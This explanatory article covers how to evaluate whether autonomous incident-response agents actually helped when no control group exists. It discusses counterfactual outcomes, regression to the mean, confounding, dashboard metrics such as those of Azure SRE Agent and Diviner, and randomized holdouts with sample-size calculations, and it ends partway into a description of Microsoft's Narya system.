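# Judging whether an autonomous agent's interventions helped when there is no control group

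## What it means for an agent's action to have helped

An autonomous agent is a program that watches a system, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person's approval. Companies now use such agents, most of which run on large language models, to operate computer services. An agent reads alerts and may respond by restarting a failing server, moving work to another machine or undoing a recent software change. Each of these responses is an intervention, an action meant to change an outcome. When the trouble then stops, the agent usually gets the credit. Whether it deserves the credit depends on what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody observed.

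*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents operate a live web application for about ninety minutes while a scheduler injects around sixty faults. The scheduler removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whatever the agent does, so a scorer who checked only whether the faults had gone would give every agent full marks. Tian and colleagues counted a repair only if the agent had acted on an affected service and there was evidence of recovery from before the scheduled removal. By that rule, none of the ten methods in the main comparison repaired more than 2.4% of faults on average.

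### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Take a single alert, and let Y be 1 if it clears within thirty minutes and 0 if it does not. The alert has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result if the agent restarts the service, and Y(0), the result if it leaves the service alone. The uplift for that alert is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). It equals +1 when the restart clears an alert that would have persisted, 0 when the restart changes nothing, and −1 when the restart breaks a service that would have recovered. Over many alerts, with E standing for the average, the average uplift is

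E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Once the agent restarts the service, we can observe Y(1), but Y(0) is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

Holland points out that a person who flicks a light switch on and off can treat the results as both outcomes of one choice only by assuming that the lamp responds the same way from one minute to the next and that the earlier flick leaves no trace. If the light had already been flickering by itself, the test would show much less. A failing server resembles the flickering light. Its load changes by the minute, and a restart empties its memory and drops its connections, so an operator cannot return it to its earlier state to see what would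 have happened otherwise.

The second way around the problem is to use averages. E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] can be estimated from different alerts if the choice of which alerts get a restart is unrelated to how those alerts would turn out with or without one, which random assignment ensures.

The notation also requires us to specify the alternative action and the time limit. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative, so a restart may have a large uplift over doing nothing but none over waiting five minutes or paging an engineer. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) points out that because everyone dies, the claim that a person would not have died but for some exposure needs a time frame. Most alerts also clear eventually, so "cleared" means little without a stated time limit. The notation also assumes that restarting one service does not affect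 the outcomes of other alerts. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference.

### A thousand alerts

Suppose a service raises 1,000 alerts a month, and suppose that someone could see both potential outcomes of each.

| Type of alert | Y(1), with a restart | Y(0), left alone | Uplift | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 700 |
| Clears only with a restart | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100 |
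| Never clears | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Would clear, but the restart breaks it | 0 | 1 | −1 | 30 |

Suppose an agent restarts a service after each of 1,000 alerts. Of these alerts, 700 would clear with or without a restart, 100 clear only with one, and 30 would clear only without one. The agent's dashboard shows 80% success because 800 alerts clear, but 730, or 73%, would have cleared without the agent. The average uplift is therefore 7 percentage points, the net result of 100 alerts helped and 30 harmed. A manager setting the agent's autonomy level (how much it may do without human approval) might decide differently based on a 7-point uplift than on an 80% success rate.

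In practice nobody has the table. The agent's log contains 800 alerts that cleared and 200 that did not. The 800 include alerts that the restart cleared and alerts that would have cleared anyway. The 200 include alerts that would not have cleared either way and alerts that the restart kept from clearing. An experiment that restarts a random half of the alerts adds one number, the 73% that clear without a restart. Each alert goes into only one half, however large the experiment, so the comparison yields only the net difference of 7 points.

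Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that data of this kind cannot fix the share of cases harmed, except in degenerate situations, and worked out the narrowest range that they allow. With no further information about the alerts, the share harmed lies between

max(0, E[Y(0)] − E[Y(1)]) and min(E[Y(0)], 1 − E[Y(1)]).

Here that gives a range from 0 to 0.20, so the restart could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 200 alerts. The number helped must exceed the number harmed by 70, so it could have helped anywhere from 70 to 270. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that the share harmed depends on how the two outcomes are related within the same case, but a trial shows only how each outcome is distributed separately.

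Recording more about each case narrows the range. Suppose 200 of the alerts come from databases, and an experiment shows that 70 of those would clear if left alone but only 45 would clear after a restart. At least 25 restarts then did harm. Of the other 800 alerts, 660 would clear if left alone and 755 would clear after a restart. Adding the bounds for the two groups puts the total harmed between 25 and 115. The operator still can't determine that the true figure is 30, but now knows to stop restarting databases.

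### Three questions that need different evidence

People who ask whether an agent helped may be asking whether a particular restart cleared a particular alert, whether restarts clear alerts on average, or whether running this agent works better than running another agent or none.

The question about a single restart is the hardest. Dawid and Musio illustrate it with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual case. When a woman took the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known, but it is uncertain whether the first caused the second. The court accepted that the highest dose might be capable of causing diabetes, but it found for the manufacturer, holding that the plaintiffs had not established that the drug caused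 the disease in either of the two test cases.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both in fact occurred. For an alert that cleared after a restart, and with random assignment to supply the two averages, their bounds run from

(0.80 − 0.73) / 0.80 = 8.75% to 0.27 / 0.80 = 33.75%.

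The true value in the example is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. Even the upper bound is well below one half, so any particular success was probably not caused by the restart, although restarts help on average. The lower bound would be exact if restarts never did harm, but in the example they sometimes do, so it is too low. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the system works can narrow the range.

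The average effect is easier to find because random assignment estimates it directly. But the 7-point average applies to this mix of alerts and may not fit any individual alert well.

Comparing agents means comparing their policies, the rules by which they choose actions from what they observe. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) defines a policy's value as the average outcome if it were deployed, and treats "no assistance" as a policy that never raises an alert. In the running example, always restarting has a value of 80% and never restarting has a value of 73%. An ideal policy would restart only for the 100 alerts that need it and reach 83%. Two agents with the same restart command can therefore differ in value because they use it at different times.

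Evidence about one policy may also not apply to the next. Chen and Oberst describe a hospital system that warns clinicians when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. If the hospital later lowers the threshold, a trial of the original policy provides no evidence about how warnings affect patients with scores between the two thresholds, because none of those patients triggered a warning. Similarly, if an operations agent begins restarting services for milder symptoms, its earlier restarts provide no evidence about whether restarting helps in those cases.

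The answers can differ. Besides counting repairs, Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic failed or ran slowly, and divided that by the amount in a run with the same schedule of faults and no agent. A simple rule-based program had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%, but its users had 11% more degradation than with no agent. A diagnosis method named OpsMem, running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired nothing but had the least degradation, at 77.4% of the no-agent level. The worst method reached 150.5%. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, and a live system does not behave identically twice, so a gap of a few points may be noise. The benchmark allows this comparison because its designers can replay the same faults with the agent switched off, which a company cannot do with a real outage.

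### Why "it acted and things improved" misleads

Many problems clear without any intervention, which is called self-recovery. Suppose a network link drops traffic for ninety seconds and the agent restarts an unrelated service after sixty. The link comes back, but the restart didn't fix it. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) classified how severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services ended. Excluding false alarms, 19.7% recovered on their own, for example because an automatic retry succeeded, while restarting or rebuilding a component resolved 3.1%. An agent that harmlessly restarted something in every incident would have been credited with fixing all of that 19.7%. The share that could have recovered alone is probably higher, since engineers fixed other incidents before anyone could see whether they would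 clear. Minor alerts may well clear more readily than severe incidents, and *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes a monitoring system at Huawei Cloud that clears some alerts automatically.

An agent can also appear to have helped when nothing was wrong. Suppose a service's response time varies around a steady average of 200 milliseconds, and the agent adds capacity whenever a reading passes 300. If readings five minutes apart have a correlation of 0.5, then after a reading of 320 the expected next one is 200 + 0.5 × 120 = 260 milliseconds, even if the agent does nothing. Half the excess over the average disappears because the agent acted on an extreme reading. Francis Galton described this effect, called regression to the mean, in the nineteenth century after noticing that very tall parents have, on average, children shorter than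 themselves. An agent that acts on thresholds always acts when readings are unusually bad, so the next reading tends to make its action look more effective than it was.

Health programmes for the heaviest users of care have faced the same problem. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, evaluators easily mistake the natural fall in use for an effect of the programme. The American "hotspotting" programme in Camden gave intensive support to patients with repeated hospital stays. In a trial published in 2020, Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 399 patients to the programme and 401 to a control group. According to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, they found no significant effect on readmission within 180 days. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol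 for a later Dutch trial, says that regression to the mean often made earlier studies of such patients inconclusive.

Confounding arises when a common cause affects both the decision to act and the outcome. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers one treatment for sicker patients, so that it looks worse even if the two treatments are equally good. Suppose that 500 of the thousand alerts are brief spikes, of which 480 would clear with a restart and 455 without one, and the other 500 are lasting failures, of which 320 would clear with a restart and 275 without one. The uplift is 5 points for spikes and 9 for failures. If the agent restarts only for spikes, 96% of the restarted alerts clear, against 55% of the rest, an apparent benefit of 41 points. If it restarts only for lasting failures, the rates are 64% and 91%, an apparent harm of 27 points. In both cases, the difference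 is the true uplift plus the gap that would have existed between the two groups without any restarts (5 + 36 in the first case, 9 − 36 in the second).

Published figures on agents can be misread in the same way. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches AI coding agents and intervenes when one goes off course, for example when the agent keeps rereading an unchanged file. The agents recovered in 90.93% of runs with a single intervention and in 79.07% of runs with several. The runs that needed several were probably harder, and *Wink* suggests that they involved complex tasks, so the lower recovery rate does not show that further interventions do damage.

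The last item on the list is other changes made at the same time. Suppose an engineer withdraws a faulty release at 14:04, the agent restarts the checkout service at 14:05, and errors stop at 14:06. Medical researchers call a change like the engineer's a co-intervention. Sunil Kripalani, in a commentary within *Implementation Science Workshop*, names co-intervention as a weakness of an evaluation that compared patients' hospital use before and after they joined a clinic, because care may have changed in other ways meanwhile. In the Microsoft data of Chen and colleagues, customers and partner companies resolved 10.0% of the severe incidents, for example by rewriting the prompts that had caused them. Faults also overlap. In the *SRE-Marathon* runs, about six were active at once, and between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one of them. When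 such an alert clears, even a full recording may not show which fault's end cleared it.

### What "no control group" means

A drug trial includes a control group of patients who do not get the drug. An agent in daily operation has no control group by default, because it acts on every case its policy selects. The log also contains cases the agent left alone, but comparing them with the cases it acted on introduces confounding, because the agent's reason for not acting can also be related to the outcome.

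An operator who wants to know Y(0) has to get it from somewhere else. One option is a holdout, a small control group made by withholding the agent's action in a randomly chosen share of cases. Another is to compare against a similar system without the agent, or the same system in an earlier month. The third is to use the agent's own logs to predict how each alert would have gone without the restart. A holdout leaves some alerts without a restart that would have cleared them. The other two options avoid this, but they depend on assumptions about untouched cases that cannot be fully checked against the agent's own record.

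## Success counts and before-and-after comparisons from deployed agents

Most operators judge an agent by how many incidents it closed, how quickly it closed them, and how these results compare with incidents it did not handle or with the period before it arrived. They already have the data, so these figures take little effort to collect. But each figure compares the agent's cases with other cases, and the difference equals the uplift only if both sets would have turned out alike without the agent.

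### Azure SRE Agent's dashboard

In 2026 Microsoft made Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates faults in online services and can repair them, available to all its cloud customers. Microsoft reported that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved over 20,000 engineering hours a month. Mitigating an incident means stopping the harm to users, even if the underlying fault remains. Microsoft did not say what it compared the agents with.

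Customers get similar figures about their own agents on a dashboard. Microsoft's *Operations Hub in Azure SRE Agent* presents them under the question "Is the agent actually helping during incidents?" Microsoft's *Track Incident Value* lists four headline figures: an estimate of engineering hours saved, an "agent-supported resolution rate", the agent's median time to mitigate beside the human median, and an average quality score from 1 to 5.

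The resolution rate is the share of incidents that the agent either mitigated alone or assisted with. According to Microsoft's Learn page *Track incident value*, the agent assisted if it provided investigation data and a person completed the repair. The definition does not require the data to have been useful. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, the agent mitigates 40 and assists with 30, people handle 20 alone, and 10 are still open. The rate is 70%. If the agent had attached an irrelevant log extract to each of the 20 that people handled alone, the rate would be 90%.

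A separate table shows the success rate for each response plan (the instructions for one kind of incident) and colours rates of 70% or more green. In the earlier example of a thousand alerts, 73% cleared without a restart, so an agent credited with every cleared alert could get a green rate without helping at all. Microsoft does not describe adjusting the success rate or the hours saved for incidents that would have resolved on their own, and it does not explain how it calculates the hours.

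The two medians cover different incidents, so comparing them does not show whether the agent is faster than a person. An incident counts toward the agent's median if the agent finished the job and toward the human median if a person did, which leaves people with whatever the agent could not solve or was not allowed to touch. Suppose engineers would fix 60 simple incidents in 10 minutes each and 40 hard ones in 60 minutes each. The agent takes the simple ones, needs 12 minutes for each, and leaves the hard ones to the engineers. The dashboard then shows a median of 12 minutes for the agent and 60 for humans. The agent appears to be five times as fast, although it took two minutes longer than an engineer would have on every incident it handled. It saved the ten hours of labour that engineers would have spent on those 60 incidents, but multiplying the 48-minute gap between the medians by 60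 would overstate the saving as 48 hours.

Faults that clear by themselves widen the gap further. If a fault clears after three minutes while the agent is working on it, it may be recorded as a quick success for the agent, whereas an engineer might not have joined by then. The agent's failures can also widen the gap. If the agent spends 20 minutes on an incident before handing it over, and time is measured from the start of the incident, those 20 minutes count towards the human median.

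The quality score is an automated rating of each finished piece of work, from 1 for completely unresolved to 5 for exceeding expectations. The rating may catch an agent that gave up or fixed the wrong thing, but it cannot show whether the fault would have cleared anyway, because the record of the agent's work does not contain that information. The average also combines incidents with scheduled tasks such as routine health checks, so it can rise just because the agent ran more checks.

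### Incidents with and without the agent's help

Incidents that an agent did not work on can serve as a comparison group, though they may not be a true control group. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several thousand incidents at Meta. The Diviner agent looks for an incident's root cause and reports to the engineers, who decide what to do and carry out the repair. The researchers classified an incident as assisted if its record showed that Diviner had been started. The median time from detection to mitigation, which includes diagnosis, coordination and recovery, was about a third as long for assisted incidents as for unassisted ones.

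A separate analysis grouped incidents by whether service experts had written diagnostic checks and workflows for Diviner, a step called onboarding. Assisted incidents took about 52% less time in groups with onboarding (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%) and 0 to 10% less in groups without custom onboarding. Ghosh and colleagues also estimated that engineering effort before mitigation was about 15% lower for assisted incidents.

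The Diviner paper warns that the differences may also reflect adoption, incident mix, staffing or observability (how much a system's measurements reveal about its state), and concludes that the comparisons do not isolate a causal effect. Teams that adopt a new tool early may be well run in other ways. Incidents during office hours may be more likely to get a Diviner investigation and also more likely to have several engineers available. Incident mix could matter because the median mitigation time in the paper's data varies more than tenfold between causes.

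The narrow confidence interval measures only how much the observed gap would vary from one sample of incidents to another, so it doesn't protect against any of these problems. As with the spikes and lasting failures earlier, the gap combines the agent's effect with whatever difference would exist without the agent. That difference is present in every sample, so more data only narrow the interval around the combined figure.

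A difference in the mix of incidents can make a useless agent appear to save a lot of time. In an invented example, quick incidents take 20 minutes and slow ones take 200, whether or not the agent assists. If 70% of assisted incidents are quick, they average 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 74 minutes. If only 25% of unassisted incidents are quick, they average 155 minutes. Assisted incidents therefore take 52% less time on average. With a thousand incidents in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 49% to 56%, although the agent's true effect is zero.

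Nobody outside Meta can tell how large this underlying difference is for Diviner, and some of it may make the agent look less effective than it is. Engineers may turn to Diviner only after an incident has proved difficult, and a fault that ends within minutes may be over before anyone starts investigating. The small reduction among groups without onboarding is also some evidence in Diviner's favour, because those groups should show a large gap too if engineers everywhere tended to use it on easy incidents. Ghosh and colleagues see the contrast as consistent with the experts' knowledge being valuable. However, experts can most easily write checks for failures they understand well, and engineers may repair those quickly with or without an agent.

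Other figures in the study suggest that Diviner's assistance does not account for the whole 52%. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations the researchers scored, and it pointed in a useful direction in 60%. If it shortened only that 60%, and all incidents would otherwise have taken equally long, those incidents would need to have become 87% shorter (52/60) to account for the full 52%. A reduction that large is hard to believe because recovery can involve repairing data or retraining a model. The calculation is rough because the useful share may be higher in the onboarded groups and an inconclusive investigation may still save some time.

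The effort figure raises a similar doubt. If time fell by 52% and effort by 15%, engineers put in about 1.8 times as much effort per hour on assisted incidents (0.85/0.48). The agent may have reduced waiting but left most of the work, or more engineers may have worked on those incidents, which is the staffing difference that the researchers mention.

In one part of the study, the researchers gave the same past incidents to Diviner and to a general-purpose agent running on the same model. Diviner's score for finding the exact cause was 11 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). This is better evidence that Diviner's design improves diagnosis, but it does not show that incidents end sooner.

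Voluntary use creates the same problem on a smaller scale. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built for a university's security operations centre, where analysts examine alerts for signs of intrusion. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves. The researchers estimate that it saved the three heaviest users 30 to 50% of their time.

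No system recorded how long tickets took without the assistant, so the baseline was each analyst's own estimate. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant and estimated 15 by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated 8 by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The assistant therefore either saved the second analyst a little time or added a lot, depending on which kind of ticket they used it for. The measured times overstate the work involved because they include interruptions, which the estimates leave out. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have picked tickets they expected the assistant to handle well.

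### A 19% benefit and its control arm

Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, studied an agent that repairs applications running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. In a step called retrieval, the agent searches its written reviews of past incidents and adds the most similar ones to its instructions before acting. To find out whether retrieval made the agent better, the researchers first compared cases with and without it, then ran a controlled test.

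An earlier analysis of a month of the agent's production runs compared incidents in which the agent had retrieved relevant reviews with incidents in which it had not. It found a 19% improvement and attributed this to retrieval. But the agent can retrieve a relevant review only if it has already dealt with a similar incident, so the analysis was comparing familiar problems with new ones. If the agent scores 0.85 on familiar problems and 0.66 on new ones, whether or not it reads any reviews, the comparison will still show a gain of 19 points. This is selection bias, in which the process that sorts cases into groups also affects how they turn out.

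The agent finds similar reviews by turning each text into a list of numbers and looking for lists that lie close together. To switch off only retrieval in the control arm of the test, Odmark and colleagues replaced these numbers with meaningless ones. A filter that normally rejects weak matches then rejected every review, so none reached the agent. They deliberately introduced three kinds of fault and tested each 20 times with retrieval and 20 times without, for 120 runs in total. Each run received a score between 0 and 1 for detecting the fault, diagnosing it, fixing it and causing no new damage.

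The average score was 0.801 with retrieval and 0.762 without, a gain of 3.9 points that was not statistically significant. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to +9.6 points, so the test does not rule out a modest benefit.

Odmark and colleagues say the 19% collapsed to 3.9 points under a proper control. But the 19% came from real incidents and the 3.9 points from three artificial faults, so the drop does not isolate the selection bias. The main reason to doubt the 19% is how the earlier analysis formed its groups, and that problem would remain even if the controlled test had found a larger effect.

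The average also hid differences between faults. When a required password or key was missing, retrieval raised the score by 5.8 points, and by 8 to 11 points in a follow-up experiment. When an application had too little processor time, retrieval lowered the average score at every setting in the follow-up, though never by a statistically significant amount. According to the researchers, this happened because the reviews most similar in wording were about memory shortages, so the agent tended to raise the memory limit when the problem was the processor.

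Early tests with only three runs per arm were misleading. For one fault, they suggested a gain of 41 points because all three control runs happened to time out. With 40 runs per arm, the difference was 0.3 points.

### Before and after the agent

Comparing the same team before and after it adopts an agent avoids having to establish which incidents the agent worked on, but other changes over the same period may affect the result. For example, Microsoft reports that Ecolab, an early user of Azure SRE Agent, reduced its daily performance alerts from 30–40 to under 10. The agent may have removed the causes of those alerts, but a team that adopts such an agent may also tidy up its alert rules, which would lower the count without making the service healthier.

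*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a study of this type in enough detail to examine it closely. A runbook is a document that tells engineers how to diagnose and repair known problems. The study involved eight engineers at Amazon Web Services who took turns on call for a data reporting service. It had two phases, each planned for eight weeks, though the second ran for nine. In the first phase, an agent read the runbooks and posted an initial assessment on every new ticket. In the second, it also reviewed each resolved ticket and suggested improvements to the runbooks. The two phases produced 232 tickets.

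D'Antonio and Xie asked, among other questions, whether the agent reduced the mean time to resolve a ticket. They conclude that incidents "were resolved faster", citing a downward trend after the third week. But the agent was active in both phases of the study, and they report no resolution times from before its deployment, so the study has no baseline for this question.

The trend also depends on where it starts. For tickets raised by automatic alarms, the weekly averages in the first phase were 2.7, 5.8, 12.9, 6.5, 3.7, 1.6, 2.4 and 0.7 days. Week three is the peak, so the following weeks could hardly fail to look better, by the same regression to the mean that flatters an agent acting on extreme readings. The weekly counts also make it possible to compare whole phases:

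| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets | 68 | 135 |
| Average days open | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Customer tickets | 9 | 20 |
| Average days open | 7.8 | 9.6 |

Both kinds of ticket took longer in the second phase. This doesn't prove that the agent's extra duties slowed anyone down, because the number of tickets had doubled and a few long ones dominate the averages. The 11 alarm tickets from week three account for half of the total ticket days in the first phase. Without them, the average for that phase would be 2.5 days.

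The study does allow a before-and-after comparison for the runbooks themselves, because the agent began suggesting edits only in the second phase. Engineers submitted 28 runbook changes in the first phase, or 0.36 per ticket, and 21 in the second, or 0.14 per ticket. It is more likely that engineers with twice as many tickets had less time for writing, as D'Antonio and Xie observed in the busiest weeks, than that the suggestions caused the drop. The easiest gaps may also have been filled already, since the runbooks had grown from about 61,000 words to 76,000 by the end of the first phase. Evaluators should consider explanations like these for welcome results as well as unwelcome ones.

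Even a proper baseline might not have been enough. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič published by Google, uses simulations and statistical analysis to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are poorly suited to judging whether a change has helped. According to results quoted in Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, Davidovič simulated three companies that adopted a product which always shortened incidents. The mean time to repair still appeared to get worse in 38% of simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third. Incident durations vary so much that a few long ones can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one.

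### Improving the figures at little cost

An operator who has only such data can still make better use of them. One improvement is to compare incidents of the same type and then average the differences:

matched gap = Σ w<sub>k</sub> (U<sub>k</sub> − A<sub>k</sub>),

where U<sub>k</sub> and A<sub>k</sub> are the average times for unassisted and assisted incidents of type k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the share of assisted incidents that are of that type. In the invented case of quick and slow incidents, the matched gap is 0.7 × (20 − 20) + 0.3 × (200 − 200) = 0, which is the right answer. Blameless suggests splitting incidents by severity, by the part of the service affected and by whether a customer or the company's own monitoring found the problem. The type should come from information available when the alert fired. The final diagnosis is less suitable, because the agent's own investigation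 may have influenced it.

Matching can also make a comparison more precise. Comparing the results of Odmark and colleagues within each kind of fault and then averaging still gives a gain of 3.9 points, but the confidence interval narrows to between about −0.4 and +8.2.

Matching removes only differences that somebody recorded, and it needs both assisted and unassisted cases of each type. It could not have corrected the 19% figure. The familiar incidents were the ones in which the agent retrieved reviews, so there were no familiar incidents without retrieval for comparison.

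The next improvement is to decide which incidents are eligible before knowing how they end, and then to count all of them, including those the agent handed over, made worse, left open or never picked up. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* describes a method that partly does this. The company counts every incident with a recorded resolution time, whether its status is closed, merged, paused or cancelled, and measures from the start of customer impact, but it leaves out incidents without a resolution time. A measure such as the share of incidents mitigated within 30 minutes, which GitLab also uses for severe incidents, can include these by treating them as failures after 30 minutes. It is also less sensitive than a mean to a few very long incidents.

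The same principle helps when engineers choose whether to use the agent. An operator can compare all incidents in teams with access to the agent, whether or not anyone started it, with all incidents in teams without access. The engineers' choices then cannot distort the result, although differences between the teams can still distort it.

Operators should also record when a problem began to clear, not just when the alert closed. Suppose errors start falling at 14:03, the agent restarts the service at 14:05, and the alert closes at 14:08 because its rule requires five minutes of improvement. The recovery began two minutes before the restart, but someone who saw only the closing time could conclude that the restart worked. Logging who or what closed the alert also helps. According to *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, engineers at Huawei Cloud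 can manually clear alerts that the monitoring system does not clear itself, once they have confirmed the repair. The recorded time for those alerts may partly depend on how busy the engineer was.

These timestamps can rule out the agent as the cause of a recovery but cannot confirm it, since a problem that starts to clear just after a restart may have been about to clear anyway. They also give a lower bound on the share of alerts that clear without intervention. If the agent usually acts five minutes after an alert, and 20% of alerts clear before it acts, then at least 20% would clear within half an hour without it. The true share is probably higher, but the log can't show how much higher because the agent acts on the remaining alerts.

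## Withholding the agent's action at random

A holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that the agent leaves alone, can show how many alerts would have cleared without the agent. Because the choice is random, comparing these cases with the rest gives an estimate of the agent's average effect. However, operators can undo the benefit of randomising by how they choose cases beforehand or count results afterwards.

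### Setting up the comparison

Before the draw, the operator has to define which cases are eligible. In the running example, an alert becomes eligible after the agent decides to restart the service but before it does so. The software records that decision for every alert, including those where it then withholds the restart. Otherwise the untouched group would include alerts for which the agent would never have restarted the service, which would bring back the confounding.

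Nobody should be able to keep a case out of the experiment because they dislike one possible result of the draw. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which software developers submitted tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that the missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most. An agent's operator can prevent cases from being held back by having software enter every eligible alert into the draw automatically.

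The software then draws a random number for each eligible alert and withholds the restart in, for example, 10% of them. The operator must also specify what happens to a withheld alert, such as no action for thirty minutes and then a page to an engineer, because the restart's effect will be measured relative to that default. If the same server raises alerts repeatedly, randomizing by server is safer than randomizing by alert, because a restart on Monday may still affect the result on Tuesday, when the restart is withheld.

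The software should log each action with its propensity, the probability with which the software chose that action, because operators often change this probability. Suppose that restarts have no effect, that 90% of alerts clear in a quiet month and 60% in a busy one, and that each month has 1,000 alerts. The operator withholds half the restarts in the quiet month and a tenth in the busy one. Over both months, 510 of 600 withheld alerts clear (85%), against 990 of 1,400 restarted ones (71%), so restarts appear to lower the clearance rate by 14 points. An analyst can correct this error by using the logged propensities to compare alerts that had the same chance of a restart, or to weight each outcome by the inverse of its propensity.

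In both groups, recovery time should be measured from the agent's decision to act. If the agent needs three minutes to drain a server's connections before restarting it, some alerts will clear during those three minutes. Some will also clear in that time in the withheld group, which has no restart to measure from. Measuring from the restart in one group and from the alert in the other would treat identical recoveries differently.

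The analyst should compare the groups as the draw assigned them, even if the agent didn't always act as assigned. Suppose the draw assigns 900 alerts to a restart, and the agent skips 90 of them because they clear before it can act. In all, 720 of the 900 clear, or 80%, compared with 73% of the withheld group. If the analyst drops the skipped alerts as untreated, the rate becomes 630 out of 810, or 78%, and the apparent uplift falls from 7 points to 5. The withheld group also includes alerts that clear this quickly, but the analyst can't drop them in the same way because they had no planned restart to skip.

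The rule also applies when engineers restart a withheld service by hand, so those alerts stay in the withheld group. If engineers do this for a fifth of withheld alerts, chosen without regard to whether a restart would help, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, and the operator needs about 1.6 times as many alerts to detect it. Keeping the overridden alerts is still better than dropping them, because they are probably the worst ones.

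### How many cases to withhold

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, use a standard sample-size formula that allows for groups of unequal size. Rearranged for a holdout, the number of withheld alerts is

n<sub>0</sub> = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/k] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²,

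where p<sub>0</sub> is the share that clears without a restart, p<sub>1</sub> is the share that clears with one, and k is the number of restarted alerts for each withheld one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a useless restart would produce a significant difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

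With rates of 73% and 80% and a 10% holdout, k is 9 and the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.0178)/0.0049, or about 344 withheld alerts. An even split (k = 1) needs about 571 alerts in each group.

| | 10% holdout | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld alerts | 344 | 571 |
| All eligible alerts | 3,440 | 1,142 |
| Duration at 1,000 alerts a month | Three and a half months | Five weeks |
| Recoveries forgone if restarts add 7 points | 24 | 40 |
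| Recoveries lost if restarts subtract 7 points | 217 | 40 |

The small holdout does less harm than the even split only if the agent's restarts help. If restarts do harm, the small holdout exposes 3,096 alerts to them before the operator finds out, while the even split exposes 571. An operator with real doubts about an action should withhold it more often, so that the test finishes sooner.

Either design can distinguish a 7-point effect from zero but cannot estimate its size precisely. If the observed difference is exactly 7 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12. Repeated alerts from the same server widen the interval because they tend to have similar outcomes. With three alerts per server and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the operator needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many alerts to compensate.

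Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* reports on 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury who were taking drugs that can affect the kidneys. Among patients whose care team received an automated alert, 23.1% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 25.3% of those whose team received no alert (p = 0.09). A trial would need about 5,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A service with a few dozen alerts a month can't detect such an effect.

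### Narya

Microsoft built random assignment into the routine operation of its Azure cloud. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a service that went into production in June 2019. Narya predicts which physical servers, called nodes, will soon fail and acts to protect customers' virtual machines running on them.

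Azure had previously treated every such node the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines there, tried to move the existing ones to healthy nodes while they ran (live migration), waited seven days, forced out any that remained and sent the node for repair. Levy and colleagues point out that under this fixed rule they could not know what another action would have achieved. About a fifth of Narya's predictions were false alarms, and moving customers' machines off a node that is not going to fail can only do harm.

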